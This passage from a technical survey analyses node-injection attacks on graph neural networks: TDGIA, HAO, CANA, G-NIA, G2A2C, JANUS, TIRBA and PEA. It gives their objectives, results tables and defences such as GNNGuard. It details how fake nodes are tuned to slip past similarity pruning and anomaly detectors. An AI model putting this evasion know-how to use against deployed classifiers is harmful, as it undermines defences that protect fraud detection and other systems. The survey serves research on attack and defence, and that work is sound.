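To choose the features, the attacker needs a loss that falls as the surrogate gets more targets wrong. The attacker could reverse the training loss and minimise $\ln p_v$, but Zou and colleagues object that its gradient grows without limit as the probability $p_v$ approaches zero, which can make the optimisation unstable. The derivative with respect to $p_v$ is $1/p_v$, which is 2 when $p_v$ is 0.5 and 1,000 when it is 0.001.

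However, this derivative is only one step of the calculation. The surrogate computes $p_v$ from the class scores with a softmax, and the derivative of $\ln p_v$ with respect to the correct class's score is $1 - p_v$, which is at most 1. The gradient that reaches the features therefore need not explode. But the ordinary loss still has a serious flaw. Because $1 - p_v$ is largest for targets that the surrogate already misclassifies, the optimiser mainly lowers $p_v$ for those targets, and it never stops because $\ln p_v$ has no lower limit.

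TDGIA uses this loss instead, averaged over all targets:

$$\mathcal{L}_v = \max(r + \ln p_v,\, 0)^2, \qquad r = 4.$$

The loss reaches zero when $\ln p_v = -4$, or $p_v = e^{-4} \approx 1.8\%$. Below that probability, the target no longer affects the features. The table shows the derivative of each loss with respect to the correct class's score. The relative sizes within a column matter more than the absolute values.

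| Probability of the correct class | Ordinary loss | Smooth loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 3.31 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 3.06 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0 |

The smooth loss pushes hardest on targets that are close to flipping or have just flipped. The graphs in these experiments have between 18 and 41 classes, so if the correct class has a probability of 1.8%, another class must have a higher one. The loss therefore keeps pushing for a while after the surrogate's prediction has changed. This margin probably helps the attack transfer to models with slightly different boundaries between classes.

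### Keeping the features in range

The optimiser also has to keep feature values within their limits. The simplest method is to clamp them, setting any value outside the limits to the nearest limit. But a clamped feature has a gradient of zero, so it can get stuck at the limit even if a different value would later work better.

TDGIA lets the optimiser adjust an unrestricted number $x$ and converts it into a feature with a sine function:

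$$\frac{\max + \min}{2} + \frac{\max - \min}{2}\,\sin(x).$$

For a range from −1 to 1, the feature is $\sin(x)$. Suppose one step takes $x$ from 0.9 to 1.7. Clamping would set the feature to 1, with a gradient of zero. The sine sets it to 0.99, with a gradient of −0.13, so later steps can still change it. The gradient is zero exactly at the limits, but a step is unlikely to land there.

### Results on fixed models

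Zou and colleagues tested TDGIA against the 12 KDD Cup defences and on two other graphs, ogbn-arxiv and Reddit, where they trained seven GNNs: a GCN with layer normalisation, SGCN, TAGCN, GraphSAGE, RobustGCN, GIN and APPNP. On every graph the attacker could add 500 fake nodes, about 1% of the number of targets. The table gives the weighted average accuracy in per cent, which gives the most weight to the most accurate defences.

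| Attack | KDD Cup | ogbn-arxiv | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.57 | 71.34 | 95.62 |
| Best contest entry (u1234) | 64.87 | – | – |
| SPEIT, rerun | 66.13 | 68.63 | 93.99 |
| FGSM, adapted | 65.04 | 68.62 | 93.80 |
| AFGSM, adapted | 64.74 | 66.96 | 93.61 |
| TDGIA | 60.49 | 58.53 | 88.14 |

TDGIA reduced the accuracy of the KDD Cup defences by 8.08 points, compared with 3.83 for the strongest baseline. Its advantage was larger on ogbn-arxiv (12.81 points against 4.38) and Reddit (7.48 against 2.01). On the KDD Cup graph, the average accuracy of the three most accurate defences fell from 70.0% to 64.5%, so the overall drop didn't come only from a few weak models.

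These figures measure evasion only and can't be converted into poisoning results. Ngo and colleagues found that Nettack, limited to one change, succeeded 27% of the time against fixed models on Cora and 33% of the time after retraining, but retraining could raise another attack's success rate by a different amount or lower it.

The comparison with the contest entries overstates how much of the improvement comes from TDGIA's method. Zou and colleagues applied their cap of 88 links, chosen to avoid the defences' filters, to every attack they ran. When they reran SPEIT's attack, it reduced accuracy by 2.44 points, compared with 1.25 points for the original contest entry. Adapted FGSM, which links fake nodes to targets at random, nearly matched the best contest entry. These reruns are a fairer baseline, and TDGIA still reduced accuracy by about twice as much as the best of them.

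TDGIA did not tailor its features in the same way. They could range from −1 to 1, well beyond the 0.4 cut-off that THUDM mention. Some of the 12 defences may therefore have deleted many of the fake nodes. If so, a narrower range could have done more damage.

According to the instructions published with their code, Zou and colleagues trained two copies of each GNN for ogbn-arxiv and Reddit, using one to build attacks and the other as a defence. This gave the attacker a different advantage, because one of the seven defences had the same design as the surrogate and differed only in its random seed. The KDD Cup defences are a stricter test of transfer because the contest teams built them independently.

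Larger budgets did much more damage. Injecting 2,000 fake nodes, about 1.2% of the number in ogbn-arxiv, cut the accuracy of several models, including GraphSAGE and SGCN, to below 10%.

### Which part of TDGIA matters most?

Most of TDGIA's advantage comes from how it chooses targets. Zou and colleagues compared its links with random links and with uniform links, which give every target the same number and were the most common choice in the contest. With smooth feature optimisation used in all three cases, TDGIA's links almost doubled the drop in weighted accuracy.

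The smooth optimisation adds less. It increased FGSM's damage to the KDD Cup defences from 3.53 to 4.14 points, and AFGSM's from 3.83 to 4.09.

TDGIA can give several links to a target with few neighbours and none to a target with many, which makes sense given the budget. On the KDD Cup graph, 500 fake nodes with 88 links each can make 44,000 links, fewer than one per target. Spreading them evenly would waste many on targets with dozens of genuine neighbours, where one more link makes little difference.

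The choice of surrogate also greatly affects how much damage TDGIA does. The table shows how many points TDGIA cut from the KDD Cup defences' weighted accuracy with each surrogate.

| Surrogate | Reduction |
|---|---|
| GCN | 8.08 |
| APPNP | 6.81 |
| GIN | 6.42 |
| RobustGCN | 6.04 |
| SGCN | 5.69 |
| TAGCN | 5.67 |
| GraphSAGE | 4.87 |

Zou and colleagues suggest that a GCN works best as the surrogate because most other GNNs are variations on it. The main result of 8.08 points uses a GCN, but a real attacker could not compare surrogates without access to the defences. An attacker who chose GraphSAGE would do only 60% as much damage, though still more than AFGSM or any contest entry did.

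### Was AFGSM a fair comparison?

The AFGSM in these tables is very different from the original attack, which Wang and colleagues designed to poison a graph against one target at a time, using binary features.

Zou and colleagues adapted Wang and colleagues' attack to tens of thousands of simultaneous targets, continuous features and models that are never retrained. They found it too slow to inject hundreds of fake nodes one by one, so they added them in five batches, as TDGIA does. The slowness is largely due to the adaptation, because Wang and colleagues' formulas give a node's features directly, whereas the adapted attack finds them by gradient steps. At 2,000 steps per injection, 500 separate injections would need a million steps, compared with 10,000 for five batches.

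The adapted version of AFGSM therefore keeps the idea of sequential injection but loses most of what made the original fast and precise. Its scores are a useful baseline for untargeted evasion, but they are not evidence that TDGIA would beat the original AFGSM at making a retrained model misclassify one chosen node. TDGIA's link rule ranks many targets against each other, so it would have nothing to rank if there were only one target.

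### Does the attack cost less than training a model?

With Zou and colleagues' settings, generating a TDGIA attack should take about as long as training the surrogate. They trained each model for 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. TDGIA optimises five batches for 2,000 steps each, which also makes 10,000. Each step runs the surrogate on the whole graph and computes gradients, much as a training epoch does. These settings don't support their claim that generating an attack takes less time because it usually needs fewer steps. The attacker also has to train the surrogate first, so the whole attack takes roughly as long as training two models.

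TDGIA still takes little computation compared with NIPA, which trains a classifier for every link it adds. Zheng and colleagues timed TDGIA with 1,500 fake nodes at 68 minutes on the KDD Cup graph and 115 minutes on Reddit. FGSM took 16 and 19 minutes, respectively. The GRB code repeats the full feature optimisation for each of the five batches, which probably explains most of the difference.

### Later tests on five graphs

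Zheng and colleagues also compared TDGIA with four other injection attacks, again on fixed models. TDGIA did the most damage on the KDD Cup graph and Reddit. It came second to SPEIT's attack on both Cora and Citeseer, and fourth on Flickr, a graph of online images. On Cora, SPEIT's attack reduced the accuracy of a GCN with layer normalisation from 83.6% to 59.5%, while TDGIA reduced it only to 72.6%.

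TDGIA appears to do much less damage in GRB's results than in the original paper. On the KDD Cup graph, it lowered the weighted accuracy of the ten best defences by 2.4 points, from 68.1% to 65.7%. The drop is small partly because GRB's formula gives the most accurate defence about 65% of the total weight, compared with 24% in the contest, and that defence lost almost no accuracy. The unweighted average fell by 5.8 points, from 66.7% to 60.8%.

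Accuracy fell most for low-degree targets, as TDGIA's score would predict. In separate attacks on each of GRB's three groups on the KDD Cup graph, average accuracy fell by 6.7 points for the targets with the fewest links, 1.9 for the middle group and 0.5 for those with the most.

The number of links the attacker could add may explain why TDGIA's ranking varied between graphs. The budget allowed new links equal to about 5% of the targets' existing links on Reddit, 11% on the KDD Cup graph, 30% on Flickr, 46% on Cora and 86% on Citeseer. Choosing between targets should matter less when the attacker has enough links to reach most of them repeatedly. Five graphs are too few to confirm this, and they also differ in other ways.

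TDGIA did especially poorly on Flickr. When Zheng and colleagues attacked only the graph's low-degree targets, average accuracy rose slightly, from 52.0% to 52.7%. Relying on the surrogate's labels may be part of the reason, since the models classify only about half of Flickr's nodes correctly, and pushing a model away from a wrong label can correct its prediction. The attack did poorly even though an error in the GRB code gave it extra freedom on this graph. The code multiplies the sine by the upper feature limit alone, so values could go down to −0.99 where the rules allow only −0.47.

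On Cora and Citeseer, TDGIA did not reduce the accuracy of models with GNNGuard, a defence that gives less weight to links between dissimilar nodes.

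## Can injected nodes be caught because they differ from their neighbours?

Injection is powerful because an attacker can give a fake node almost any features. Chen and colleagues argue that this freedom also explains GNNGuard's success against TDGIA, because the most damaging features are very different from the target's and make the fake node easier to detect. An attacker who accepts a little less damage can often get past the defence by choosing features closer to the target's.

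### Replacing an added link with an added node

Chen and colleagues compare the best possible injection attack with the best possible modification attack on the same fixed model, a GNN without its nonlinear functions. Their first theorem is that if a modification attack can make up to $\Delta$ changes, an injection attack with at most $\Delta$ new nodes can do at least as much harm:

$$\min_{\text{at most } \Delta \text{ new nodes}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}} \;\le\; \min_{\text{at most } \Delta \text{ changes}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}.$$

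A lower attack loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$ means more harm. The theorem assumes there is no defence, that every node has at least one link, that the budget is small compared with the graph, and that features can take any value in a range that includes zero.

The proof turns each change into a new node. Suppose a modification attack links the target $u$ to a node $v$ from another class. The injection attacker instead places a new node $w$ between them, linked to both. In a one-layer model, the modification and the injection add these terms to the target's sum, respectively:

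$$\frac{x_v}{\sqrt{(\tilde d_u+1)(\tilde d_v+1)}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{x_w}{\sqrt{3\,(\tilde d_u+1)}}.$$

The 3 counts the new node's two links and its self-link. The terms are equal if

$$x_w = \sqrt{\frac{3}{\tilde d_v+1}}\; x_v.$$

Since $v$ has at least one link, $\tilde d_v$ is at least 2, so the multiplier is at most 1 and the new features stay within the allowed range. If $v$ has ten links, the new node's features are half of $v$'s. With more layers, $v$'s own features also reach the target through $w$, so the equation for $x_w$ gets longer but remains linear. A fake node linked only to the target can replace deleted links and altered features in a similar way.

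At this point the injection has the same effect on the target as the modification. The attacker can still adjust $x_w$ and will do so only if it increases the damage.

The comparison favours injection because it counts a new node with two links as equal to a single new link. The mapping reproduces the prediction only at $u$. To have the same effect on $v$, the new node would need $u$'s features instead of $v$'s. Chen and colleagues extend the result to ordinary nonlinear GNNs only on average, assuming that every path through the network is equally likely to be active. The theorem assumes a fixed model, so it does not cover poisoning.

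### Why the most harmful features stand out

To adjust the new node's features, the attacker can use projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step moves the features slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error, then clamps them to the allowed range. Chen and colleagues prove, for an idealised graph, that these steps never increase the cosine similarity between the fake node and its target:

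$$\text{sim}(x_u, x_w) = \frac{x_u \cdot x_w}{\|x_u\|\,\|x_w\|}.$$

This measure is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The target's features are evidence for its true class, so the features that are the strongest evidence against that class tend to point away from the target's.

In a made-up example, each node has two features between −5 and 5. The model adds up each feature across a node and its neighbours, and predicts class A if the first total is larger than the second. The target has features (4, 3) and one genuine neighbour with features (4, 1). The totals are 8 and 4, so the model predicts class A. The most harmful fake neighbour has features (−5, 5), which changes the totals to 3 and 9 and flips the prediction.

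Now suppose a defence deletes every link with a similarity of 0.1 or less. The similarities to the target are

$$\text{genuine: } \frac{4\cdot 4 + 3\cdot 1}{5 \times 4.12} \approx 0.92, \qquad \text{fake: } \frac{4\cdot(-5) + 3\cdot 5}{5 \times 7.07} \approx -0.14.$$

The defence keeps the genuine link and deletes the fake one, and the prediction returns to class A.

Chen and colleagues' second theorem is that with such a defence, injection does no more harm than modification. It keeps the conditions of the first theorem and adds several more:

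- The injection attack comes from a modification attack that only adds links, with each link replaced by a node as above.
- The attacker plans it on a linear surrogate, trained on at least one node from every class, and optimises the features with PGD.
- A node's features encode its class and nothing else. With $C$ classes, the entry for the node's own class is 1 and every other entry is $-1/(C-1)$.
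- The defence deletes links whose similarity is no higher than the lowest similarity between any two linked nodes in the clean graph.

This result is weak because its assumption about features allows only two similarities between genuine nodes, 1 within a class and $-1/(C-1)$ between classes. If the clean graph contains even one link between classes, the threshold is $-1/(C-1)$, and the defence also deletes any link between classes that a modification attack adds. Injection then does no more harm than modification partly because the defence blocks both. The proof also sets aside as "unlikely" the case in which a fake node's link stays above the threshold, although an attacker who knows about the defence would aim for that.

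The experiments are better evidence. Chen and colleagues found that when pruning defences were in place, ordinary injection attacks did almost no damage, while modification attacks still changed some predictions.

### How GNNGuard weighs neighbours

Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, designed their defence for poisoning attacks that change links. It can be added to most GNNs, and it recalculates the weight of every link in each layer:

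1. It computes the cosine similarity between the two linked nodes, using their features in the first layer and their hidden vectors after that.
2. It divides each similarity by the total over the node's neighbours. If $n$ neighbours have a nonzero similarity, the node itself gets a weight of $1/(n+1)$ and the neighbours share the rest.
3. A small learned function takes the link's weight as seen from each end. If its output is below a set threshold, GNNGuard deletes the link by setting its weight to zero.
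4. It blends the result with the weight from the previous layer, so that the graph doesn't change abruptly between layers.

The last step is

$$\omega_{uv}^{k} = \beta\,\omega_{uv}^{k-1} + (1-\beta)\,\hat\alpha_{uv}^{k},$$

where $\hat\alpha_{uv}^{k}$ is the weight after pruning in layer $k$ and training chooses $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1.

A link has a different weight at each end because each node has its own set of neighbours. For a fake node with one link, that link carries all of the neighbour weight, while for a target with many similar neighbours, it carries very little.

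The released code compares every pair of nodes, which is too slow for large graphs. Chen and colleagues wrote a version that compares only linked nodes and replaces the learned function with a fixed similarity threshold, usually 0.1. They also built RGAT, a graph attention network that ignores dissimilar neighbours.

### Adding similarity to the attack

An attacker can respond by making similarity part of the objective. Chen and colleagues call their version the harmonious adversarial objective (HAO):

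$$\min_{G'} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}(G') - \lambda\,\frac{1}{N_I}\sum_{w} \text{sim}\Big(x_w,\; \sum_{j \in N(w)} \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j d_w}}\Big).$$

The added term is the similarity between a fake node's features and the weighted sum of its neighbours' features, averaged over the $N_I$ fake nodes. A larger $\lambda$ produces fake nodes that resemble their neighbours more closely but do less damage to an undefended model.

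In the example above, the attacker could choose (0, 5) instead of (−5, 5). The fake node's similarity to the target rises from −0.14 to 0.60, so its link survives pruning. The totals become 8 and 9, which still flips the prediction, but by 1 instead of 6. A defender could raise the threshold to 0.7 and catch this fake without losing the genuine neighbour. That would be harder on real graphs. In Computers, a graph of products that customers buy together, the average similarity between a node and its combined neighbours is only 0.31.

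HAO compares a fake node with all its neighbours combined, while the defence checks each link separately. A fake node linked to targets from several classes could resemble their combination but still differ from some of them, so the defence could still flag those links.

Chen and colleagues tested attacks with and without HAO on six graphs and 38 defence models, all in the inductive evasion setting. The models are variants of six GNNs with different combinations of layer normalisation and adversarial training, and 12 of them prune links. The table shows accuracy in per cent when the attacker targets every test node. "Pruning" is the better of GNNGuard and RGAT without extra hardening. "Combined" is the best model with several protections, and this model can differ between cells.

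| | Cora | Citeseer | Computers | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pruning:** no attack | 85.7 | 74.9 | 93.2 | 70.8 |
| TDGIA | 83.4 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 64.5 |
| TDGIA with HAO | 57.0 | 60.9 | 74.8 | 49.4 |
| **Combined:** no attack | 87.3 | 75.9 | 93.3 | 71.4 |
| TDGIA | 85.7 | 75.3 | 91.4 | 71.0 |
| TDGIA with HAO | 79.5 | 72.5 | 90.4 | 63.6 |
| **Network that ignores links** | 61.8 | 65.6 | 84.1 | 52.5 |

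On all four graphs, TDGIA with HAO made the better pruning-only defence less accurate than the network that ignores links. The combined defences held up much better. On Cora, the best of them against this attack was a GCN with layer normalisation and adversarial training, which doesn't prune links.

These budgets were large. On Cora, the attacker could add 60 nodes with 20 links each, equal to 23% of the existing links.

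Chen and colleagues also attacked sets of 800 chosen targets on larger graphs. On the KDD Cup graph, TDGIA reduced the accuracy of the best combined defence from 67.0% to 54.8% without HAO and to 29.9% with it. The budget of 150 fake nodes with 50 links each allows about nine new links per target, roughly as many as the average paper in the graph already has. In the same comparison on Reddit, accuracy was 93.6% without HAO and 88.7% with it.

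HAO helped much less on average across all 38 models. On Cora, adding HAO to TDGIA lowered average accuracy from 66.9% to 65.2%, and on ogbn-arxiv accuracy barely changed. Most of the models don't prune, so adding HAO only weakens the attack against them. For example, a GCN with normalisation between its layers and adversarial training kept 49.5% accuracy on Citeseer under plain TDGIA and 57.5% under TDGIA with HAO.

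TDGIA's remaining weakness may come partly from how it chooses links, since it assumes that the injected nodes' features will do as much harm as possible. Chen and colleagues therefore designed a variant, ATDGIA, that stops adding links to a target once the surrogate misclassifies it. With HAO, this variant reduced the better pruning defence's accuracy on Cora to 42.2%, compared with 57.0% for TDGIA.

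### Unnoticeable to whom?

Chen and colleagues call an attack unnoticeable if it changes the distribution of similarity between nodes and their neighbours by less than a set amount. They prefer this to checking how many links each node has, because shuffling all the features in a graph would destroy its meaning without changing any links. In practice, they count an attack as unnoticeable if it gets past a pruning defence.

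An attack that passes this test can still fail others. In *Adversarial Camouflage for Node Injection Attack on Graphs*, Tao, Cao and colleagues (2022) ran five anomaly detectors on fake nodes from G-NIA, their earlier single-node attack. The detectors caught 98% of the fakes on a graph of Amazon products, and still caught 91% when the attack used HAO. Once the defender deleted the suspected nodes, G-NIA's misclassification rate fell from about 99% to about 20%, no higher than without an attack.

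Tao and colleagues define camouflage more broadly, requiring a fake node and everything within two links of it to look like a random draw from the neighbourhoods of genuine nodes. Their method, CANA, trains a second network to tell fake neighbourhoods from real ones and penalises the attack whenever that network succeeds. Another penalty makes the fakes differ from each other, which would remove the duplicates that make GANI's nodes easy to find.

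The table shows misclassification rates in per cent for TDGIA on a Reddit graph of about 10,000 posts. Isolation forest is one of the five detectors.

| | GNNGuard | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 17.6 | 9.2 |
| TDGIA | 26.3 | 15.5 |
| TDGIA with HAO | 50.5 | 8.2 |
| TDGIA with CANA | 25.8 | 28.8 |

HAO nearly doubled the damage against GNNGuard but made the attack useless against the detector, while CANA did the reverse. A defender who used both checks would be much harder to fool than one who used either alone. The attacker also had a very generous budget, with one fake node for every target and 20% of all nodes as targets.

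A human reader could also catch an injected node. In a citation graph, the attacker has to write a fake paper, and a feature vector that helps the attack may not correspond to any readable text. Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Intruding with Words*, converted the fake vectors into text and then computed new features from that text, as a defender would. On Cora, a GCN had 87.2% accuracy without an attack. The best attack that injected vectors directly reduced it to 31.1%, but TDGIA's vectors reduced it only to 76.5% after conversion to text. HAO made the vectors easier to convert and lowered accuracy to 71.5%, though the text was still incoherent. When a language model wrote readable fake papers instead, TDGIA left accuracy at 84% or more. An attacker who has to submit a plausible paper may therefore be unable to do most of the damage seen in vector-level experiments on such graphs.

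An owner who trains on a poisoned graph usually has no clean copy to compare it with, so they don't know the threshold in the second theorem. High training accuracy doesn't show that the graph is clean either. Chen and colleagues found that a GCN could fit almost 100% of its training labels on Cora even after they replaced all the labels with random ones.

### JANUS

*JANUS* (2025) presents an attack that tries to make both the features and the surrounding links of a fake node look genuine. It generates one node and one link at a time, using reinforcement learning. The reward is the increase in the target model's classification loss, with a bonus for a wrong prediction, so the attacker needs feedback from the model. Three other terms shape what it generates:

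- An optimal transport term, which measures how far one distribution has to move to match another, compares the fake node's features with those of well-connected genuine nodes near the target. Since there is only one fake node at a time, the formula reduces to its squared distance from the nearest of them.
- A second network tries to tell altered parts of the graph from real ones, as in CANA.
- The generator receives a code, and a further network must be able to recover that code from the altered graph. This is meant to make the generator learn recurring patterns in the graph instead of treating every target separately.

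With one fake node and one link per target, JANUS made an undefended GCN misclassify 60.7% of targets on Cora. The attack by Ju and colleagues reached 39.1% and TDGIA reached 31.2%, compared with 19.1% under no attack. On Citeseer, JANUS reached 66.9% and the next best attack 50.3%. TDGIA did worse partly because it gets no feedback from the target model.

JANUS also beat TDGIA with HAO against GNNGuard on Citeseer, with a misclassification rate of 60.4% compared with 49.6%. The attacker injected 1,000 nodes into a graph of 3,327, which is too many to be stealthy. In a separate test of JANUS's components, the rate against GNNGuard was 56.7%. That test probably used the budget of one node per target, because its rate for an undefended GCN, 66.9%, matches the result under that budget. If so, GNNGuard reduced the misclassification rate by only about ten percentage points.

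On the Amazon graph, an isolation forest scored 0.48 at separating JANUS's nodes from genuine ones and 0.90 at separating those from TDGIA with HAO. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The difference is large, but it comes from one general-purpose detector on one graph. A defender who knew about JANUS could generate examples of its nodes and train a detector on them.

The component test also suggests that stealth does not always reduce damage. Without its stealth terms, JANUS caused the undefended GCN to misclassify only 43.2% of targets, down from 66.9%. Reinforcement learning may search badly without guidance, in which case the stealth terms help by keeping the search close to realistic nodes. HAO, by contrast, starts from a gradient attack that already finds harmful features efficiently.

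### When genuine neighbours differ

A fraudster in a payment network may be linked mostly to honest customers, so a defence that deletes links between dissimilar accounts could delete the evidence of fraud.

Chen and colleagues tested two graphs, Chameleon and Squirrel, in which only about a quarter of links join nodes of the same class, compared with 81% in Cora. The table shows accuracy in per cent without any attack. The middle column gives the result for the best model with a single protection. On every graph except Computers, that model doesn't prune.

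| | Better pruning defence | Best with one protection | Network that ignores links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.7 | 86.0 | 61.8 |
| Computers | 93.2 | 93.2 | 84.1 |
| Chameleon | 61.9 | 65.2 | 50.2 |
| Squirrel | 37.3 | 43.9 | 32.5 |

With pruning, scores were 3.3 points lower on Chameleon and 6.6 lower on Squirrel, but almost unchanged on the other two datasets. The deleted links may not account for all of that loss, since the models also differ in other ways. Pruning still scored higher than ignoring the links altogether.

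The loss could have been worse, because nodes from different classes can have similar features. The average similarity between a node's features and the combined features of its neighbours is 0.62 on Chameleon and 0.58 on Squirrel, about the same as on Cora (0.59) and well above Computers (0.31). The proportion of links within a class is therefore a poor guide to how many genuine links a feature-based defence will delete.

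Tao and colleagues argue that HAO suits only graphs where neighbours are alike. The results on Chameleon and Squirrel only partly support this. HAO made TDGIA more effective against the better pruning defence, lowering accuracy from 62.0% to 46.4% on Chameleon and from 35.7% to 31.5% on Squirrel. But it weakened the plain PGD attack on Chameleon, where accuracy averaged over all the defences was 38.0% with HAO and 33.2% without it.

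For such graphs, Zhang and Zitnik suggest having GNNGuard compare nodes' structural roles instead of their features, using counts of the small patterns of links around each node. They tested this on artificial graphs of 1,000 nodes in which a node's class depends only on its role. Nettack reduced one GNN's accuracy from 89.1% to 45.0%, and GNNGuard brought it back to 77.5%. Nettack only changed links between existing nodes, whereas an injection attacker chooses all of a fake node's links and so also has some control over the node's role.

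## How much must an attacker know and control?

An attack can succeed in an experiment because the attacker has hundreds of fake nodes, a copy of the target model, or features that nobody could produce on a real site. Several studies have removed these advantages one at a time. All the attacks below are evasion attacks, which leave the model fixed, except GraphTextack, which poisons the training graph.

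### One fake node with one link

Tao and colleagues allowed the attacker one fake node with one link for each target. To find out how much such an attacker could achieve, they first used OPTI, a slow method that starts again for every target and adjusts the fake node's features and link together against a model the attacker can see. A GCN then misclassified 100% of targets on a Reddit graph of 10,004 posts, 98.6% on a graph of 10,494 Amazon products and 95.0% on Citeseer. On Citeseer, the fake node could have up to the highest number of active features found in any genuine node. When it was limited to the average number, the rate was 87.0%.

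OPTI takes 1.17 seconds per target. G-NIA, the main attack in the paper, trains a generator that can attack new targets without optimising again. It works in two steps:

1. A small network produces the fake node's features. Its inputs are a vector for the target and the surrogate's weights for two classes, the target's own and the likeliest wrong one.
2. Another network takes the same inputs plus the new features, and scores the target and each of its neighbours. The fake node links to the one with the highest score.

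G-NIA's choice of link depends on the features, whereas TDGIA fixes the links before it has any features. During training, G-NIA replaces picking the highest score with a differentiable approximation and adds random noise to encourage exploration.

Tao and colleagues trained the generator on 80% of the nodes and attacked the other 20%. The GCN misclassified 99.9% of the targets on Reddit and 98.8% on the product graph, about as many as with OPTI. Attacking all the test nodes on Reddit took 5 seconds with G-NIA and 2,333 with OPTI. These times exclude training, so G-NIA saves time only if the attacker has many targets.

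Each attack starts again from the clean graph, so the 99.9% doesn't mean that one fake node can break the whole network. An attacker who wanted all 2,000 or so test nodes to fail might need a fake node for each. When one fake node had to attack three nearby targets and was allowed more links, the success rate was 92.6% on Reddit and 63.5% on Citeseer.

When Tao and colleagues hid the features from the link network, the rate on Reddit fell to 62%. They take this as evidence for choosing features and links together. But the only candidates for a link are the target and its neighbours, and always linking to the target might do as well. Their comparisons don't include that rule.

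### Learning from the target's predictions

G-NIA needs either the target model or a surrogate. Ju, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Let Graph be the Go Board*, present an attack called G2A2C that needs neither. The attacker has the graph and its features, and can ask the target model to score altered versions of the graph. Three networks learn from the scores:

- A node generator reads the part of the graph around the target and produces the fake node's features. It rounds them to 0 or 1 if the genuine features are binary.
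- An edge sampler gives each existing node a probability and draws one to link to.
- A value predictor estimates the total reward still to come.

The reward for adding a link is the increase in the target model's loss $\ell$, with a bonus if the prediction changes:

$$r_t = \ell(G'_{t+1}) - \ell(G'_t).$$

The loss compares the new prediction with the model's original one, so the attacker doesn't need the true label. This reward reflects how much damage each link does, whereas NIPA's reward is plus or minus one.

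After each attempt, G2A2C compares the total reward with the predicted value. If the predicted value was 0.5, a reward of 0.8 makes the choices behind that attempt more likely in future, while a reward of 0.2 makes them less likely. This method is called advantage actor-critic. Ju and colleagues describe the attack as gradient-free, but only in the sense that it doesn't need the target model's gradients, since it still uses gradients to train its own networks.

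The table shows the GCN's misclassification rate in per cent, with one fake node and one link per target. Features are binary on Cora and Citeseer and continuous on the other three graphs.

| | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Reddit | Amazon products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 18.4 | 21.1 | 21.9 | 8.5 | 24.3 |
| TDGIA | 29.5 | 44.2 | 67.2 | 91.8 | 93.3 |
| G-NIA | 24.3 | 36.5 | 68.3 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
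| G2A2C | 36.3 | 49.4 | 74.1 | 98.7 | 97.4 |

All three attacks did much more damage on the graphs with continuous features. A single fake node was nearly always enough to cause a misclassification on Reddit, but on Cora even the best of these attacks left almost two-thirds of the nodes correctly classified. With three fake nodes per target, G2A2C reduced accuracy to around 10% on all eight graphs in the study.

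Ju and colleagues argue that surrogates mislead the attacker when the target has a different design. Their results offer little support for this. They kept a GCN as TDGIA's surrogate and changed the target from a GCN to each of three other GNNs, on three graphs. If the mismatch were a serious problem, G2A2C's lead over TDGIA should have grown, but it shrank in seven of the nine tests.

Using a surrogate with different training data from the target model may weaken an attack more than using one with a different design. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Navigating the Black Box* that TDGIA succeeded much less often when its surrogate was trained on different data from the target model.

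### Steering the search towards another class

TIRBA, an attack that Lan and Yuan published in July 2026, also uses actor-critic learning and the target model's scores. Two networks process the graph around the target in parallel, one for features and one for links, and exchange their intermediate results. The attack still generates the features first, then uses them to choose any links beyond the first.

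TIRBA also gives the search a direction. Finding a harmful combination of 1,433 features by trial and error is slow, so the attack takes the class that the target model ranks second and averages the features of nodes in that class. It adds this average $C$ to the generator's raw output $z$ before sampling the features:

$$z_g = z + \alpha C,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the guidance.

With one fake node and one link, TIRBA made a GCN misclassify 63.8% of targets on Cora, compared with 33.1% for G2A2C and 48.0% for a gradient attack. On PubMed, TIRBA raised the misclassification rate from 23.7% to 88.8%, but a random fake node raised it to 62.8%.

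These results provide little evidence about the benefit of choosing features and links together. TIRBA always links the fake node to the target first, and the budget in this comparison allows only one link, so its advantage must come from better features. Removing the class average also weakened the attack more than removing any other component.

TIRBA's fake-node features may also be less constrained than G2A2C's. Its published formula produces fractions between 0 and 1 and has no rounding step. If the attack injects these fractions unchanged, a defender could find the fake node on Cora by looking for any value other than 0 or 1.

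### One query and no training

*PEANUT* describes an attack, PEA, that needs no training and only one query, which must return the model's final output for every node. But the attacker must also be able to give links fractional weights.

The derivation uses a two-layer GCN without the nonlinearity. Let $B$ hold the weights of the new links, with a row for each genuine node and a column for each fake one. If the fake nodes' features are all zero and the existing weights don't change, the genuine nodes' scores change by

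$$Z' - Z = B B^{T} X W.$$

A fake node with no features still does harm because it creates two-step paths between genuine nodes, which then mix each other's features.

PEA looks for the largest possible change when the squared weights add up to at most $\Delta^2$. The attacker can't see $XW$ and uses the scores $Z$ from the query instead. The solution is

$$B = \Delta\, u v^{T},$$

where $u$ is the dominant eigenvector of $ZZ^{T}$ and $v$ is any vector of length 1, such as one that treats all the fake nodes alike. Each genuine node's scores then change by a multiple of the same vector. PEA sets negative weights to zero, so all the affected nodes move in the same direction.

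This tends to push them into a single class. On Cora with 10% fake nodes, a linear GCN's accuracy fell to 28.2%, and its F1 score (which combines a class's false alarms and misses) fell to an average of 7.2% over the seven classes. A model that put every paper into one class could have the same accuracy, with an average F1 score of 6.3%.

The table shows how many points of accuracy the linear GCN lost on Cora.

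| Fake nodes | TDGIA | G2A2C | Random weights | PEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 (1%) | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 135 (5%) | 16.0 | 9.8 | 33.3 | 41.6 |
| 270 (10%) | 29.5 | 19.7 | 56.4 | 58.7 |

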